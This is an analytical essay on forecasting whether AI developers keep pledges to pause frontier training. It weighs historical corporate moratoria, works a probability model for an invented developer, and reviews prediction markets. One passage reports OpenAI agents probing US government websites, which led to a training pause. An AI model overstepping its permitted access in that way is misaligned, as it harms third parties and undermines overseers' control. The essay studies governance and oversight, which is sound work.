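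AI companies have already been sued over public statements that fell far short of a contract. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the same day, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to each company slowing down on its own.

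The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while lobbying for regulation, though he was giving a personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for broad protection. Critics of big technology companies, including Hanley and Rao (2026) in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

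Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle than the companies suggest. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. Until a company obtains such a letter, antitrust law makes a joint pause less likely, which weakens the strongest reason for optimism.

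### The objection that AI is too different

The record is still worth using even with all these adjustments, though a critic could conclude that there are too many of them. Past promises are informative to the extent that they resemble the new one in whatever decides the outcome, and a case that shares one important feature with a pause pledge still shows something about that feature.

The critic then claims that an AI developer's decision will depend on the combined effect of very high stakes, fast rivals, hidden conduct and a trigger the developer judges for itself. These are probably the features that matter most, but nobody has shown that they interact in a way that adjusting for each one separately would miss. If their effects are roughly additive, it is useful to study Axon for the stakes, DuPont for the trigger and Meta's unannounced code for the secrecy.

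The critic would also be right that none of the eleven pledges had all four features. Anthropic's 2023 promise had them, and the company withdrew it before it faced a serious test. That is the closest match available, but it is only one case.

A forecaster should drop the corporate record only if critics can offer a better comparison. Arms control is a candidate because it involves high stakes and secret programs. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, which supports a lower estimate of how well a pledge will hold when outsiders can't see whether it is being kept. But governments in a treaty can retaliate against a member that breaks it, while a company that makes a unilateral pledge has no partner to punish it.

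Scientific moratoria are closer in subject to an AI pause than corporate product moratoria are. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February. Those scientists judged the danger for themselves, as AI developers do. But they gave up only months of work, while a pause could cost AI developers billions of dollars. The biologists also depended on public funders who could enforce the rules that followed.

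Each of these classes fits AI in some respects and not in others, so a careful forecaster would consult all of them and give a wide range. Someone who rejects them all must rely on what the companies say about themselves, which is weaker evidence. The objection also gives no reason to expect more from a unilateral pause, because all four of the features that make AI unusual push a company toward continuing. For a company deciding alone, the rate at which past pledges survived is therefore better treated as a rough upper bound than as a central estimate. A joint or legally required pause could be more likely to survive than that rate suggests, since rivals would have to stop too.

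## Working out a forecast for one pledge

Suppose that in December 2026 Ostrand, an invented frontier developer, promises to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fall short, and not to start again until they are adequate. Its rivals promise nothing. Suppose also that Ostrand's safeguards really will fall short in December 2028. Ostrand keeps its promise only if four things happen:

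1. Survival: the pledge is still in force in December 2028.
2. Admission: Ostrand says publicly that its safeguards have fallen short.
3. Stopping: Ostrand halts all the training that the pledge covers.
4. Staying stopped: Ostrand does not restart until the safeguards are ready.

Each of these has some probability of happening if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance that all of them happen. That chance can be low even when each probability is fairly high. Four probabilities of 70% multiply to 24%, and four of 60% multiply to 13%.

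### The chance that the pledge survives

If a pledge has a constant hazard rate *h*, its chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*ht*). Rates estimated from past corporate moratoria range from about 0.05 endings a year, with lenient coding and Monsanto included, to about 0.20, with stricter coding and only the most comparable pledges. The chance of a pledge lasting two years is 90% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher one.

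None of those pledges was a promise to pause AI development. Anthropic's was, and it ended after 2.4 years. One way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to count Anthropic's case in full and multiply the historical endings and years by a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

*h* = (3*w* + 1) / (39.1*w* + 2.4)

The seven most comparable pledges had 3 endings in a total of 39.1 years in force, counting only open withdrawals and plain resumptions as endings. Giving these historical cases a weight of one-fifth reduces them to 0.6 endings in 7.8 years. Adding Anthropic gives 1.6 endings in 10.2 years, or about 0.16 a year. At that rate, Ostrand's pledge has a 73% chance of surviving.

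| Weight on the historical cases | Endings per year | Chance of surviving two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 82% |
| 1/2 | 0.11 | 80% |
| 1/5 | 0.16 | 73% |
| 1/10 | 0.21 | 66% |
| 0 (Anthropic only) | 0.42 | 43% |

The weight of one-fifth is a judgement. It still gives the older cases more than three times as many years as Anthropic's, which seems generous enough given how little most of the companies in those cases had at stake. The evidence is thin whatever the weight. If the uncertainty about the hazard rate follows a gamma distribution with shape 1.6 and rate 10.2, the 95% range is about 0.01 to 0.48 endings a year, which puts the pledge's chance of survival between 39% and 97%.

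Adding only Anthropic's pledge is also a little unfair, since that pledge attracts attention partly because it failed. OpenAI's promise to halt at its "critical" tier dates from April 2025 at the latest. Counting its 1.7 years without an ending raises the survival chance to 76%. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the document containing that promise after an unreleased model, Astra, came close to the critical threshold for hacking. If the revision drops the promise, there will be two endings and the survival chance will fall to about 65%.

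A constant rate probably also overstates the chance that Ostrand will keep its pledge, because the risk of withdrawal is likely to be greatest just before a company would have to give something up to keep its word, as it was with Anthropic's pledge. The example therefore uses 73% as its middle value but bases its low value on Anthropic's case alone.

### Three inputs that rest on judgement

No sample is large enough to give rates for admission, stopping and staying stopped. The best evidence comes from two short interruptions at OpenAI in 2026.

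On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and, separately, "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the critical threshold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) put the finding more firmly, saying that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a critical risk and that its framework committed it to pause in that case. OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were still on hold on August 18, but smaller training runs and product work continued.

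This is the closest any developer has come to keeping a pause pledge after its trigger was met. It is hard to know how much the pledge contributed, because OpenAI might have paused after the break-in anyway.

OpenAI paused again in September, after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, after an 11-day pause. OpenAI announced the restart about three weeks later, on October 23, saying it had tightened security and cut off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

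The last column of the table shows the total when one input moves between its low and high values and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Range of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 43% | 73% | 90% | 5% to 9% |
| Admission | 30% | 50% | 80% | 5% to 12% |
| Stopping | 40% | 60% | 85% | 5% to 11% |
| Staying stopped | 15% | 35% | 70% | 3% to 15% |

Admission gets a middle value of 50% because OpenAI disclosed an inconvenient result about its own model, though in hedged language. The low value is there because the tests Ostrand runs on itself could be ambiguous, and because DuPont rejected forecasts of ozone loss for years. The high value would suit a failure that outsiders could see, or a company with independent evaluators on site.

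A company that has just told the public its safeguards are inadequate will find it awkward to keep training, and its employees will notice if it does, so it is more likely than not to stop. But Ostrand could halt only some of its training and call that a pause, which would not satisfy a pledge to halt all of it. The high value fits a company that has just had a serious accident.

The chance that Ostrand stays stopped depends on how long the safeguards take to build. If they take ten months, Ostrand holds out 35% of the time with a 10% chance of giving up in each month, and about 15% of the time with a 17% chance. The high value of 70% corresponds to the 10% monthly chance and safeguards that take between three and four months. The stops that developers have announced so far lasted 11 days, two weeks and at least six weeks, so nobody has observed what happens in the tenth month. OpenAI has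 accepted one lasting burden, since it expects the new safeguards to add about 20% to the computing that parts of its training require.

With the middle values, the forecast is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.077, or about 8%. It ranges from under 1% with all four low values to 43% with all four high values.

The forecast is most sensitive to the estimate for staying stopped and least sensitive to the one for survival, which is the only input that the record of past moratoria can supply in numbers. Asking engineers how long the safeguards will take would improve the forecast more than finding another dozen old pledges.

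### When multiplying makes the total too low

The 8% could be an underestimate if the forecaster forgets that each chance assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose Ostrand is equally likely to be a determined company or a reluctant one. The chances of admission, stopping and staying stopped are 80%, 90% and 60% for a determined company, and 20%, 30% and 10% for a reluctant one. The averages are 50%, 60% and 35%, the same as the middle values above, and they multiply to 10.5%.

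But the determined company gets through all three steps 43% of the time and the reluctant one less than 1% of the time, so the true chance is about 22%. After accounting for survival, this correction raises the forecast from 8% to 16%. A reluctant company rarely admits anything, so an admission is good evidence that Ostrand is determined and should raise the chances of the later steps.

The middle values for stopping and staying stopped are guesses meant to describe a company that has already made that admission. If a reader thinks they describe an average company instead, a figure nearer 16% would be more appropriate.

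### A second version in which rivals are bound too

Now suppose a law, or a set of contracts with a shared auditor, requires every leading American developer to stop if the auditor finds that one of their models has become too capable for its safeguards.

| Input | Ostrand alone | Rivals bound too | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 73% | 85% | Ostrand cannot withdraw by editing its own policy |
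| Admission | 50% | 75% | The auditor decides |
| Stopping | 60% | 85% | Continuing would be an open breach, with penalties |
| Staying stopped | 35% | 65% | Domestic rivals are not pulling ahead |
| Total | 8% | 35% | |

The total more than quadruples even though no single input doubles. These values are also judgements. Low values of 70%, 50%, 60% and 35% would give 7%, and high values of 95%, 90%, 95% and 85% would give 69%. Survival is well short of certain because a legislature can repeal a law and a joint agreement can collapse when one member leaves, as the distillers' did. The estimate for staying stopped is no higher than 65% because Chinese developers would still be free to continue. Inspection might eventually cover them too. *Who Can Say No?* points out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

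A pause also achieves more if it binds rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the risk of catastrophe as 75.0% when labs race and 4.1% when they coordinate. In this model, a voluntary pledge on speed does little unless it binds every lab. Imposing a 25% "safety share" on all labs without coordinating their speed lowers the risk only to 53.6%.

The 35% assumes the arrangement exists. If there is a 20% chance that one will be in place by December 2028, the overall forecast is 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 8%, or about 13%. That 20% is no firmer than the other inputs. Condon reported that President Trump said in September the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI's leaders called for shared safety standards on the day Anthropic announced its delay, and that calls for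 new restrictions are growing as control of Congress changes hands.

### Published forecasts of a pause

Most published forecasts are about whether a developer will pause at all, which is easier than keeping a pledge until safeguards are ready. On the forecasting site Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three.

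In *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), Metaculus asked about a safety pause in all training runs above a certain size before 2026. The combined estimate of 85 forecasters was 2.5%, later falling to 0.1%. Under the rules of Manifold's copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, even a one-day pause would have counted. OpenAI's partial pause came in summer 2026, after the deadline. The forecasters may have been right about 2024 and 2025, but their estimates would have been a poor guide to 2026.

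Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, used a much looser definition. Under the terms in its *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or "any other AI research, for safety reasons". Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed the contract for a pause before 2027 at 13%. If *The New York Times* reported OpenAI's August pause, it seems to satisfy that wording, which would mean 13% was too low. The market was small, with about $27,000 traded by February 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, one user complained there that companies "routinely pause development" over safety concerns.

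By October 10, 2026, after both of OpenAI's pauses, Polymarket traders saw a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). Anthropic announced its delay on November 30, a month after that deadline.

The closest match to Ostrand is a play-money market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, which gave an 11% chance that those commitments would delay the company's more powerful models by a month or longer. In the first version of the example, Ostrand has a 22% chance of stopping (0.73 × 0.50 × 0.60) and an 8% chance of staying stopped until its safeguards are ready. The market's 11% falls between these, but the agreement is looser than it looks because the market's figure also allows for the trigger never arriving, whereas the example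 assumes it does.

Forecasters thought a joint promise was more likely than a pause by a single developer, though a promise is easier to make. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) concerned a commitment by several developers to constrain their models' capabilities before 2026. The estimated probability fell from 10% to 0.5%.

### Common mistakes

Each mistake in the table changes the forecast for Ostrand alone, sometimes by a lot.

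| Mistake | Sign | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting untested pledges as kept | The sample includes products that nobody could yet sell | Adding Monsanto's 27 years raises survival from 73% to 82% |
| Treating withdrawal before the trigger as compliance | Someone defends a company by saying it never broke its pledge | Counting Anthropic's 2.4 years without an ending raises survival to 89% |
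| Double-counting competition | "Rivals would continue" appears as the reason for several low inputs | Cutting three inputs by a fifth each halves the total, from 8% to 4% |
| Treating a partial pause as a full one | The announcement says "some" training, or omits what continues | Raising stopping to 85% lifts the total to 11% |
| False precision | The forecast has a decimal place and no range | "7.7%" hides a range from under 1% to 43% |

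Double-counting is the hardest of these to avoid, because competition can affect more than one step. The survival estimate already reflects competition through Google's and Anthropic's withdrawals. In the example, the growing lead of Ostrand's rivals lowers only the chance of staying stopped. A forecaster who also wants to lower the chance of admission should have a separate reason, such as tests that the company can interpret as it likes.

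### A checklist for reading a new pledge

A forecaster should put these questions to the full text.

1. What stops? Training, internal use and release are different promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on their commitments to halt, and none got more than 50%. OpenAI lost marks because its promise to "halt further development" does not cover withdrawing a model already in use.

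2. Does the text say "will" or "may"? The same study quotes xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". That sentence permits a shutdown but doesn't require one.

3. What does the company measure danger against? Meta promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" certain threats, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release it from the promise. The 2023 White House commitments originally covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Wang and colleagues note, so a company that merely caught up with the leader owed nothing new.

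4. Who decides that the trigger has arrived, and what happens if they are unsure? OpenAI's new monitoring rules are a good model here. If its teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run. Most pledges let a company continue while it investigates.

5. What permits a restart? "When we are confident" leaves the decision to the company, whereas a named standard or an outside auditor's approval does not.

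6. What happens if rivals continue? The answer may be far from the main promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts its commitments related to competitors in an appendix.

7. How can the company change the text? *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic, argues that the policy had always warned that key commitments might go if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so a quotation even a few months old may be out of date.

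8. When does the promise expire? The White House commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A weak law could end a promise like that while requiring less of the company.
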